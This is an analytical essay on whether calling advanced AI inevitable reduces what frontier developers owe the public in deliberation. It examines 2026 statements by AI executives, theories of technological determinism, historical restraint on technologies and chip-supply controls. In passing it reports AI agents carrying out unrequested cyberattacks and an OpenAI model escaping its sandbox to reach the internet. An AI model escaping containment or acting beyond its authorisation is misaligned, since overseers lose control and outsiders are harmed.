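# Do Claims That Advanced AI Is Inevitable Change How Much Public Deliberation Developers Owe?

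## The claim that advanced AI is inevitable, and the dispute about it

Some leaders of the few companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), along with many other people, hold that far more capable systems will come whatever any one company, government or electorate decides. They usually argue that if one developer stops, a rival company or country will carry on. Critics reply that these systems result from decisions by particular people who could decide differently, and that calling the systems inevitable shifts responsibility away from those people. The dispute bears on what developers owe everyone else. If nobody can affect whether or when advanced AI arrives, asking the public about it looks like a formality, but if somebody can, the people who will live with the results have a claim to be heard before the decision is made.

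Both views appear in one executive's writing from the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei mainly argued for delay because safety research needs the time. He added that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for "the necessary public deliberations" would be welcome.

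In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. Yet Amodei also wrote that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile put off a training run. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy.

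So an executive who thinks that stopping is infeasible could still move a date. A six-week change is small, but it is some evidence that someone can control timing at that scale. It isn't evidence either way on whether anyone could hold the whole field back for years.

The replies to Amodei took several positions. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, and asked why a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should help set the speed for everyone. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver should stop. Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, also fears terrible harm from AI, but thinks that nobody can uninvent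 it or boycott it out of existence, and that regulation can do very little about it. Her essay suggests that belief in inevitability is not just a sales pitch.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what they decide

The number of companies at the frontier is small by any count, though it depends on what one counts. Writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal cite figures from the 2025 AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, showing that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, with their direct affiliates, trained over 70 percent of the models that took the most computing. *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog essay that argues against inevitability, counted only two companies in August 2026, both in the same city, with costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That count is strict, since it leaves out Google.

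These developers, meaning both the companies and the executives who decide for them, choose how large a model to train, on what data and for which abilities. They also choose how fast to go. Anthropic's delay is one example of a decision about speed. Another is OpenAI's pause in training in September, after one of its models escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. Landymore reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worries that AI is moving too quickly, and implies that Altman is himself able to do something about it.

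Developers also decide what to release, to whom, and with which safeguards. They decide whether to let AI build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This process has already partly begun. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, on the same day that its chief scientist called for an industry slowdown. That figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much the work is worth. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to improve later ones. Amodei had earlier called for a wait of 60 days.

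It matters which of these decisions an inevitability claim is about. Someone can believe that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking) will exist one day and still believe that a board is free to start a training run in January instead of November.

### What public deliberation means

Public deliberation here means informed, reasoned discussion that is open to those affected, with a way for its result to influence the decision. Each part of this definition excludes something that people often offer as a substitute for deliberation.

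An opinion poll on, say, how long a developer should wait before a new model helps build the next one would record what a sample of people already think, including the many who have never considered the question. None of them would have to hear or give reasons. In a consultation, an agency publishes a proposal and collects written comments, which it can use in its decision. But commenters don't have to answer each other, and organisations with staff to write submissions have an advantage. Lobbying can be very well informed, but it is one interest group pressing its case on officials, often in private. Ordinary legislation binds everyone, which deliberation by itself does not, but a legislature can pass a bill on a party-line vote after little discussion with anyone the bill affects. Hearings can bring deliberation into lawmaking but don't guarantee it.

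Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would have employee-like access to a company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Their work may be valuable, but it would not give anyone else a say in what those commitments should be.

A citizens' assembly, in which a group of ordinary citizens studies a question and makes a recommendation, comes much closer. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan suggests giving such assemblies real authority over whether a town adopts contested uses of AI such as facial recognition. He answers the worry about expertise by arguing that citizens can judge whether predictive policing should exist without understanding backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors. His argument works well for policing, where the effects fall on people who know their own streets. It applies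 less easily to the choice between 14 days and 60, where much depends on technical facts that few people outside the companies know.

### Technological determinism

The belief behind inevitability claims is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. This view is older than AI, and hardly anyone now holds it in such a simple form. Three writers did much to refine it.

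The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in a 1967 essay, "Do Machines Make History?", that technologies arrive largely in a set order because each depends on knowledge and industrial skill built up through earlier ones. This helps explain why separate inventors so often reach the same device at about the same time. But Heilbroner tied the power of machines over society to a particular period, when markets had freed technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. On his account, technological change seems inevitable partly because institutions are weak, and stronger ones could alter that.

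In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how people come to fit their aims to the means they have, and how societies drift into arrangements that nobody chose. Taylor Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of technological determinism's political implications, and says that determinism's antidemocratic slant is well recognised among scholars of technology. If citizens believe a technology is unavoidable, they have no reason to argue over it.

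By 2015, "determinist" was mostly a word that critics used to dismiss an opponent. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, thought this was a mistake, and in "On Technological Determinism" he proposed a mechanism that could make determinism partly true. States and firms that adopt a technology with a military or economic advantage tend to grow at the expense of competitors that don't, and the rest copy them or fall behind. No one has to intend the overall result. The outcome can look fixed over decades and across many countries, while people in any single laboratory or ministry are visibly making choices. Both observations can be correct because they are made at different scales. On this account, competition makes an outcome hard to resist but not inevitable, because the pressure would weaken if the rivals changed the terms on which they compete.

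Hector MacIntyre's *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (2015) defends determinism more thoroughly, dividing it into an inexorability thesis and an autonomy thesis and arguing that both are plausible. On the other side, the philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, writing in Stuff, calls the determinist argument about AI exaggerated and oversimplified. The article's best example is the smartphone, which seemed a fact of life for some fifteen years, until evidence of harm to teenagers led school districts across the United States to ban phones. The bans show that a public can reverse something that had seemed settled. But they restricted only the use of phones, which companies kept making, and the dispute over frontier AI is largely about its development.

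### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the case for owing the public little runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will come regardless of what any particular company, government or public decides.
2. What comes regardless is nobody's choice.
3. Developers owe public deliberation only where there is a choice to make.
4. So developers owe little public deliberation over whether advanced AI comes, or how soon.

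The argument depends heavily on what "regardless" means. In the first premise, it means that no single actor can prevent the outcome. The second premise needs the stronger meaning that all the actors together could not prevent it either. Dafoe's mechanism would support the weaker reading but leave the stronger one open.

Most critics dispute the first premise. According to *On Inevitability*, something inevitable could not be so centralised. A few companies push the frontier, a small set of researchers moves between them, and they have adopted the same methods at about the same time. Only the United States and China are in the race. Karpf objects that regulation shapes market incentives, so a technology's path depends on the rules around it. Cecile would defend the premise, and her side has some merit even if the industry is as concentrated as its critics describe, because we can't infer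 from the number of leaders today how many there will be once the methods spread and computing gets cheaper.

Both sides' summaries oversimplify Amodei's position. He accepts something close to the first premise about whether AI can be stopped, but he denies that the way it arrives is fixed. He also wants a slower pace and more time for deliberation, so he can't accept the conclusion as it stands. OpenAI's leaders hold a similar position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as the news of Anthropic's delay, Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also ask for deliberate choices about what kind of world to build. Calling it imperative to continue implies that continuing isn't inevitable, since urging people to keep building makes sense only if they could stop.

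Critics of the second premise distinguish an outcome from a person's part in it. Even if some company was always going to train a model of a given capability, a particular company trained it, on a date its executives chose. O'Sullivan goes further, arguing that the outcome looks certain only because of earlier choices about funding, attention and legitimacy.

The third premise gets the least attention. De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal seem to grant it, since they write that if the pace is predetermined then politics is "merely a performance", and they take this as a reason to resist the "if". Cecile's essay suggests otherwise, since she thinks nobody can undo AI but still calls for a fight over the shape it takes. Similarly, a town that cannot stop a river from flooding still has to argue about where to put the barriers and who will pay for them.

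### Each side at its strongest

Developers can defend building advanced AI without claiming that it is inevitable. They argue that many actors can build it, or soon will be able to, and that some of these are authoritarian states. A careful company that withdrew would give up cures and economic growth and leave the field to less careful builders. If it stays near the front, it can change how the others behave. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. On this view, the public should deliberate about safeguards, uses and pace, which are still open, rather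 than about whether to build AI, which no single public can settle. Even the sceptical philosopher in Stuff finds the national-security part of the reasoning compelling, but warns that it draws attention away from the possibility of arms control. The strength of the case depends on how many capable rivals there are and whether they would agree to limits.

O'Sullivan, a critic of the inevitability claim, argues that predicting advanced AI helps bring it about, which can happen without anyone lying. Investors put in money because advanced AI seems near, researchers follow the money, governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies, and other kinds of AI research are left underfunded. The forecast date stays close enough to justify spending now and far enough off to postpone accountability. Each company then cites the others as its reason for hurrying. The history gives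 this account some support. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's backers founded it partly out of fear that AI would end up in Google's hands. Former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic. Both companies were attempts at a more responsible alternative, and each added a competitor. If people created the race in this way, then whether to run it was always a public matter, and calling that choice closed means taking a side. The account explains why people would believe in inevitability better than it shows the belief to be false, because a race that began in human choices can still be very hard for any one company to leave.

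## Stating an inevitability claim so that it can be tested

How hard it is to leave the race is at least partly a factual matter. But nobody can check the claim that "advanced AI is inevitable" against the facts until whoever makes it specifies what will happen, in what form, by when, and whose decisions supposedly make no difference.

The event needs a definition because people use "advanced AI" for different systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, Amodei (2026) uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This is a demanding standard, though less demanding than superintelligence. AI has already met part of it. The definition includes proving unsolved theorems, and Landymore mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis,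 which was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two people could look at the same systems in December 2026 and disagree about whether the inevitable event has happened.

A system's form includes who controls it, what safeguards it has, and whether anyone can download it. Developers seldom claim that these are fixed in advance. In November, Amodei wrote that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. So a legislator who accepts that some powerful system is coming has learned very little about its form.

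The most important part of an inevitability claim is whose decisions supposedly could not change the outcome, and speakers leave this part out most often. Without it, the same words can express any of the following claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One company cannot prevent it | Rivals would reach the same capability soon afterwards | Rivals are far behind, or mostly copy the leader |
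| One country cannot prevent it | Developers elsewhere have the chips, money and researchers to carry on | Developers elsewhere depend on that country's chips |
| All governments together cannot prevent it | Developers could hide the training, or enforcement would fail even if the major powers tried | Frontier training needs sites that inspectors can find |
| Governments could prevent it but will not | Politicians gain nothing by trying, or do not trust each other | Governments sign and enforce an agreement |
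| Nobody should prevent it | The benefits outweigh the risks, or the wrong people would get there first | The risks outweigh the benefits, or delay would cost little |

People often say "cannot" when they mean "will not" or "should not". An executive who says "we can't stop" may mean that investors wouldn't accept it. A complete claim might be that some developer will have trained a superintelligent system by the end of 2032, even if the United States bans such training on its own soil. Whether or not that claim is true, people would know what to look for to test it.

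### The missing date

Fernando Borretti argued in *On Inevitability*, in August 2026, that the word "inevitable" misleads because it covers the entire future of humanity. Over that long a period almost anything will happen, and human extinction is certain, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can therefore defend the word by pointing to the distant future and then use it to settle what to do this year. In Borretti's example, someone observes that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, which may well be right, and concludes that we should build superintelligent AI today. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the fact that something will happen eventually is no reason to make it happen now.

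Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is the deadline in years. The essay's example is "AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Counting from the essay's date, the deadlines fall in August 2031 and August 2036.

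Borretti thinks that even the version with a date is false, mainly because so few companies and countries are competing to build frontier AI, which is expensive. Preventing superintelligence would be close to hopeless if a lone genius could run one on a laptop. The spread of nuclear weapons would once have been a better candidate for inevitability, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, but none of the three has them today.

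Putting a date on the claim improves it, but "10-inevitable" is still incomplete because it leaves out whose decisions are supposed to make no difference. Someone could accept that superintelligence is 10-inevitable whatever any one company does, but deny that it is 10-inevitable whatever the United States and China do together. Borretti's evidence mostly bears on the second claim. A small number of builders makes it easier to see how governments could stop the work, but it doesn't show that they will, or that one builder's withdrawal would make much difference.

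Borretti also warns that fixing any probability at 100% distorts thinking. People who are certain that superintelligence is coming will look for a way to make it safe, however slim the chance, and never consider not building it. Borretti imagines an executive who reasons that superintelligence is inevitable and coming soon, "so we need to build it first". Such an executive will go ahead with whatever system is ready, even if the company's AIs keep escaping containment. The executive has moved from predicting that some AI will come to concluding that the company should train or release this one now. The forecast alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The executive would also need to show that this particular system is better than what a rival would build, and that training or releasing it this month is better than doing so after six more months of testing.

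### A worked example

A hypothetical forecaster puts the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the end of 2032 at 90% under present policy. The estimate falls to 85% if one leading company stops, and to 40% if the United States and China both enforce limits.

A board member at the company could fairly say "we cannot stop it". Stopping would take off five percentage points and leave the outcome very likely. But "nobody can stop it" would be false on the same figures, since with both governments enforcing limits, superintelligence by 2032 is less likely than not. (It would also be too strong to say that the two governments can stop it. They would still face a 40% chance of failing.)

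So a high probability doesn't make an outcome inevitable. We have to check how much the probability changes when somebody decides differently. Let A be the outcome and d a decision open to some actor. A is inevitable relative to that actor if P(A | d) stays close to 1 for every such d, including the actor's most determined attempt at prevention. In the example, the lowest value of P(A | d) is 0.85 for the company and 0.40 for the two governments acting together.

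The figures have to describe what the decision would cause, which can differ from what an observer would infer from it. A company that suddenly stops has probably seen something alarming, and its rivals may have seen it too. The news could therefore lower observers' estimates even if the decision itself had no effect.

A forecast can also be high because the forecaster doubts that anyone will try to prevent the outcome. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the two governments will enforce limits, and assumes that present policy continues otherwise. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. Someone who hears only "80%" may conclude that little can be done, although the governments could lower the probability from 90% to 40% by enforcing limits.

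Now suppose that officials hear this forecast, lose heart, and the chance of enforced limits drops to 5%. The overall figure rises to 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 90% = 87.5%, so the forecast has made its own outcome more likely although nothing about the technology has changed. Amodei recognises this effect in pessimistic forecasts, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Predictions of advanced AI can work the same way, as O'Sullivan argues, though this arithmetic can't show how much they influence governments.

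A single deadline can also hide a delay. If the company's withdrawal moved the most likely year from 2029 to 2030, the probability for 2032 might hardly change, yet everyone would have another year to prepare. Asking for the same probabilities at two or three dates would make such a delay easier to see.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes joint limits under which governments would halt dangerous advances in capability and keep today's safe applications available. The institute has long warned about superintelligence. A draft agreement isn't evidence that anybody would sign it, but it lets someone who insists that nobody can stop AI specify where such an agreement would fail, whether in getting signatures, detecting violations or punishing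 them.

### What developers have said, 2023 to January 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" the creation of superintelligence. The Independent changed "difficult" to "impossible" in its headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, and the first sentence of the article said OpenAI had warned that such AI is "unavoidable". People most often come to describe a likely outcome as certain in this way, after someone shortens a hedged sentence and later speakers quote the short version.

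The original sentence combines a claim about whether people could stop advanced AI ("difficult") with one about whether they should try ("risky"). According to the OpenAI post, stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. The Decoder reported this along with the three executives' view that the limits and goals of such systems should be set democratically. Their position was closer to "governments could perhaps stop this, but only by means nobody should accept" than to "nobody can stop this". A critic can test it by asking whether narrower measures, such as tracking the specialised chips that training requires, could stop development without surveillance of everybody.

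Altman's language in 2025 was harder to test. TechRadar quotes a line from his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon", followed by the statement that the takeoff had started. Nothing that crosses an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, can return, so the image suggests that it is too late for anyone to turn back. But Altman doesn't specify in that line what has become irreversible or whose efforts would now fail. TechRadar adds that his 2026 statement of OpenAI's principles was milder and mentioned AGI only in passing.

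Amodei's January 2026 essay contains the most explicit inevitability claim of the group. Amodei writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", but gives no date in that sentence. Amodei then says powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out", and cautions that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood, since AI may not advance as fast as expected. In a footnote, Amodei expresses growing confidence that AI will surpass people across the board, with some uncertainty remaining. The "rite of passage" sentence, quoted alone, is therefore a stronger claim than the essay as a whole supports.

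Amodei is firmer in the closing pages. He calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", and says that its creation probably became inevitable when humans invented the transistor, or perhaps when they learned to control fire. This is the undated kind of claim that Borretti objects to. It could be true whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2127, so it can't support a conclusion about what to do now.

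Amodei also gives better reasons. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei can't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop too, given the economic and military value of AI and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal.

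These reasons address separately each group whose decisions supposedly wouldn't change the outcome, which few inevitability claims do. They also get weaker as the group gets larger. The point about one company is a forecast that outsiders can check by measuring how quickly rivals catch up. The point about all governments rests on an author seeing no way to prevent the outcome, and someone else may see one. Amodei also complains that American policymakers have rejected even modest measures because there is so much money to be made, but their unwillingness to act doesn't show that the country can't.

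Amodei softens the conclusion in the essay's next paragraph, where he sees a path to a "slight moderation" of AI development. Democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment, which would hold those states back for a few years, until they could make their own. The democracies could use some of that lead to build more carefully. This moderation may not be slight. If powerful AI may be one or two years away, even one extra year is a large change in the schedule. By September, Amodei was writing that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

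Many readers took away the firm version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming a commitment to racing and "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". Mowshowitz quotes the line about a "slight moderation" but treats it as far too little for the danger, and points out that the essay doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. This last complaint is fair, and it matters for testing the claim, because "we have no way to slow down" may be true only as long as nobody builds one.

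### Developers who did not make the strong claim

In the same month, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a different line at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his reply, which began "I think so". This suggests that his main objection to pausing is that the other companies haven't agreed to it. The answer doesn't show how likely they are to agree, and an executive risks little by endorsing a pause on a condition that may never be met.

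Hassabis also said around that time that it "may be a good thing" if AI moves more slowly. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* connected the remark to shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. If such shortages slow AI, its timetable isn't fixed, but an unplanned shortage isn't evidence that governments could deliberately create one.

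Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body that Hassabis had proposed by July. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every model, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Semafor reported that the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if the tests uncovered major risks. The compulsory tests would control which models reach the American market, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a laboratory in another country from training a dangerous model. A person could therefore support the whole scheme and still believe that one country can't prevent superintelligence.

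Many employees have avoided the strong claim too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, also in July, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The request makes sense only if the signatories think that AI development could be slowed in principle but that the tools to do so do not exist yet. Whether those tools remain missing depends partly on how the government responds.

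Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and wrote that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until developers share safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). That expectation is hard to reconcile with a claim that the pace of AI is inevitable, but not with a claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually.

### The statements of autumn 2026

In January Amodei treated both stopping and "substantially slowing" AI development as untenable. In November he called only stopping or pausing "infeasible", and said the industry needed to slow down. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the "slight moderation" of January and the pacing of November both rely on the democracies keeping a lead and using part of it for safety. Still, a legislator who had taken the January sentence at face value would have ruled out a policy that he was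 recommending by September.

The reasons for the change were mostly about whether slowing down was desirable. The two concerns that Amodei raised in September made it more urgent but no easier. The White House later set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauds in a footnote to the November essay and which does bear on feasibility. The hotline is far from an enforceable limit, but it gives the two governments a channel they lacked in January.

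The phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" makes two separate claims, and the reasons that follow mainly support the second. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. Each is a reason why people should not stop. Only the one about authoritarian states bears on whether they could, and only if those states would carry on, which the January essay argued and the November one largely takes for granted. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible, so "infeasible" has to mean that the field as a whole can't stop, and a rebuttal has to address that claim rather than whether Anthropic could stop.

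Altman's recent statements are mostly about what should happen. In August, he said that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future", and he wanted society's choices to steer the direction of AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, 2026). On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They added that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

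As a promise about one company, this commitment is compatible with inevitability, because someone else could build what OpenAI refuses to. But if every developer made the commitment and kept it, and nobody found a way to preserve human control, none of them would build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman must therefore regard "never" as a possible outcome, at least for today's developers acting together. They argue for shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, and they say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". They are objecting to the disadvantage of acting alone, but the pause shows that OpenAI can act alone despite it.

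The post describes limits that would loosen as safety methods improve, and it leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit would lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which training run OpenAI would have to refuse in order to keep its word.

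## Testing whether AI development can be slowed or stopped

There are three ways to check the claim that nobody can slow AI down. One is to ask whether people have ever held back a technology that others wanted. Another is to look for something frontier AI depends on that somebody could withhold. The third is to look at what several developers did after announcing in the autumn of 2026 that they wanted to slow down.

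### Four attempts at restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made the historical case for restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments and companies have delayed, dropped or never built a surprising range of technologies, including some that many people thought inevitable. Examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis.

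Some of these examples look weak. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Dropping a technology because it worked poorly is little evidence that people could resist one that works well. Maas reasonably replies that hindsight also misleads us in the other direction, because we remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. When we do notice an abandoned project, we tend to assume it could never have worked.

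Economic value doesn't seem to guarantee that people will pursue a technology either. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces that are weaker than most of us think. (The vaccine example also shows that restraint can cost a great many lives.)

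Four better-known cases are more useful for judging AI, because their outcomes differ.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that somebody would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, since the feared accidents had not happened. By 1978 researchers had produced human insulin in bacteria.

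The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest precedent for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability improvements without stopping development. It was voluntary and short, and the people doing the work started it to gain time to write rules. But most of them worked at universities on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules by withholding money, and hardly anyone was yet selling a product made with the technique. Frontier AI developers have customers and investors to satisfy. The Asilomar conference is also a poor model of public deliberation, because the scientists largely settled the rules among themselves.

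Restraint on human germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, has lasted longer, with one famous breach. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned the work, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it striking how little any country pursued the technique, even without explicit coordination and though it might make a country more competitive.

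The norm against human germline editing restrained nearly everyone, but it failed to stop one determined scientist, He Jiankui. The consequences were limited because his breach affected only a few children. If a single breach led to an uncontrolled superintelligence, it would be a disaster. But he needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, whereas training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money that a lone violator is much less of a worry, at least for now.

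Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that spread less than forecast. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four when he spoke, and there are nine today. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which they abandoned. South Africa went furthest, dismantling six finished bombs around 1990. Kennedy's forecast applied only if governments failed to act. But governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, the United States protected allies who might otherwise have wanted their own bombs, and inspectors tracked nuclear material.

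How encouraging this is for AI depends on whether people are calling the first superintelligence inevitable or its spread. The treaty limited how many states got the bomb after others already had it. Nobody stopped the first bomb, and none of the four nuclear powers of 1963 has given up its weapons. The case therefore gives much more support to keeping superintelligence from spreading than to preventing anyone from building it. Advanced chips are a bit like enriched uranium, in that both are hard to make and require large plants. But someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, while someone who steals a bomb has only one. Models can also bring their owners a regular income, unlike bombs.

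The Biological Weapons Convention is the main counterexample. The treaty, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

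The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a real precedent for the worry that authoritarian states would sign an AI agreement and carry on in secret. But the convention had no inspection regime, and a weapons laboratory can look very much like a vaccine plant, while a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is harder to disguise. A violator may also gain more from breaking an AI treaty. The Soviet programme broke the convention for nearly two decades without giving Moscow a decisive advantage over the countries that complied. Many people who favour racing think a secret lead in superintelligence would be decisive, and if they are right, an AI treaty would need much more reliable detection of violations than the biological one had.

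Maas doesn't claim that the record makes restraint on AI likely. In past cases, states and companies gave up a technology more easily when the development path was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the whole line of research, or when the public disliked the idea. Maas thought in 2022 that all of these conditions were weaker or missing for AI. The first two still look that way. Public dislike may have grown, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) says that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful AI development. But a preference stated in a poll is much weaker than the revulsion that met He Jiankui.

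### Where somebody could apply control

Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent superintelligence, thinks the best place to intervene is the supply of specialised chips. Developers would report how much computing they use to train and run their models, and governments would cap it by law. Security features built into the chips could help enforce the cap. Aguirre argues that this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced ones. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict the supply to everyone else, though they would find it harder to limit their own use.

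Capital is also concentrated, since few organisations can now afford to build a frontier model. Investors could in principle block development by refusing to fund it, but they are more likely to push for speed, and a government that wants a frontier model badly enough can pay for one itself.

Skilled staff have some power because they are scarce, and a company can't run an AI training programme if the people who know how refuse. In July, 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, which suggests that some would cooperate with one. But rivals can hire such people away, and AI is taking over part of their work. One of the three measures published in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the share of AI research that AI performs. As that share rises, a developer depends less on employees who might object.

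Even a government that controlled the chips would have to decide which uses to limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing that companies use to make models more capable, under a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their work. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one, so that companies could use the rest of their computing for safety research and outsiders could still use the models. In unclear cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let capability research through. They leave out activities that need little computing, which makes the rule simpler to apply but is risky if a small experiment can lead to a much better training method.

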